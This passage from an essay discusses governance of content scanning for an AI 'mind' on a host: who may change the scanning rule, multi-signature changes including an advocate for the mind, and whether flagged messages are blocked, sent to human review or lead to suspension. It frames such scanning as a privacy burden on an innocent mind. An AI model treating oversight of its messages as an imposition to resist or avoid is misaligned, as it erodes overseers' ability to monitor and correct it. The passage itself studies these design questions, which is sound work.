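### Who writes the rule, and what follows a flag

In every column of the last row, somebody can change the rule. No proof can show that the rule is just, and the same is true of a list of images. The parties could require several signatures for any change, including one from an advocate for the mind. But someone would still have to choose the signatories, and a mind that could not move to another host would have little say in the choice.

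These designs also don't specify what happens when a message fails the scan. The scanner might only block it, or it might send it to a human reviewer, or the host might suspend the mind until someone investigates. An enclave can enforce any of these responses equally reliably, so the choice among them is political.

The choice matters most to a mind that has done nothing wrong, like the one in the earlier example that got about five false flags a day. To show that a flagged letter was harmless, the mind would have to let somebody read it. It could prove that a second classifier had passed the letter, but the overseer might reasonably answer that the first had not. With each flag, the mind would have to choose between showing a private letter to a reviewer and leaving it unsent.
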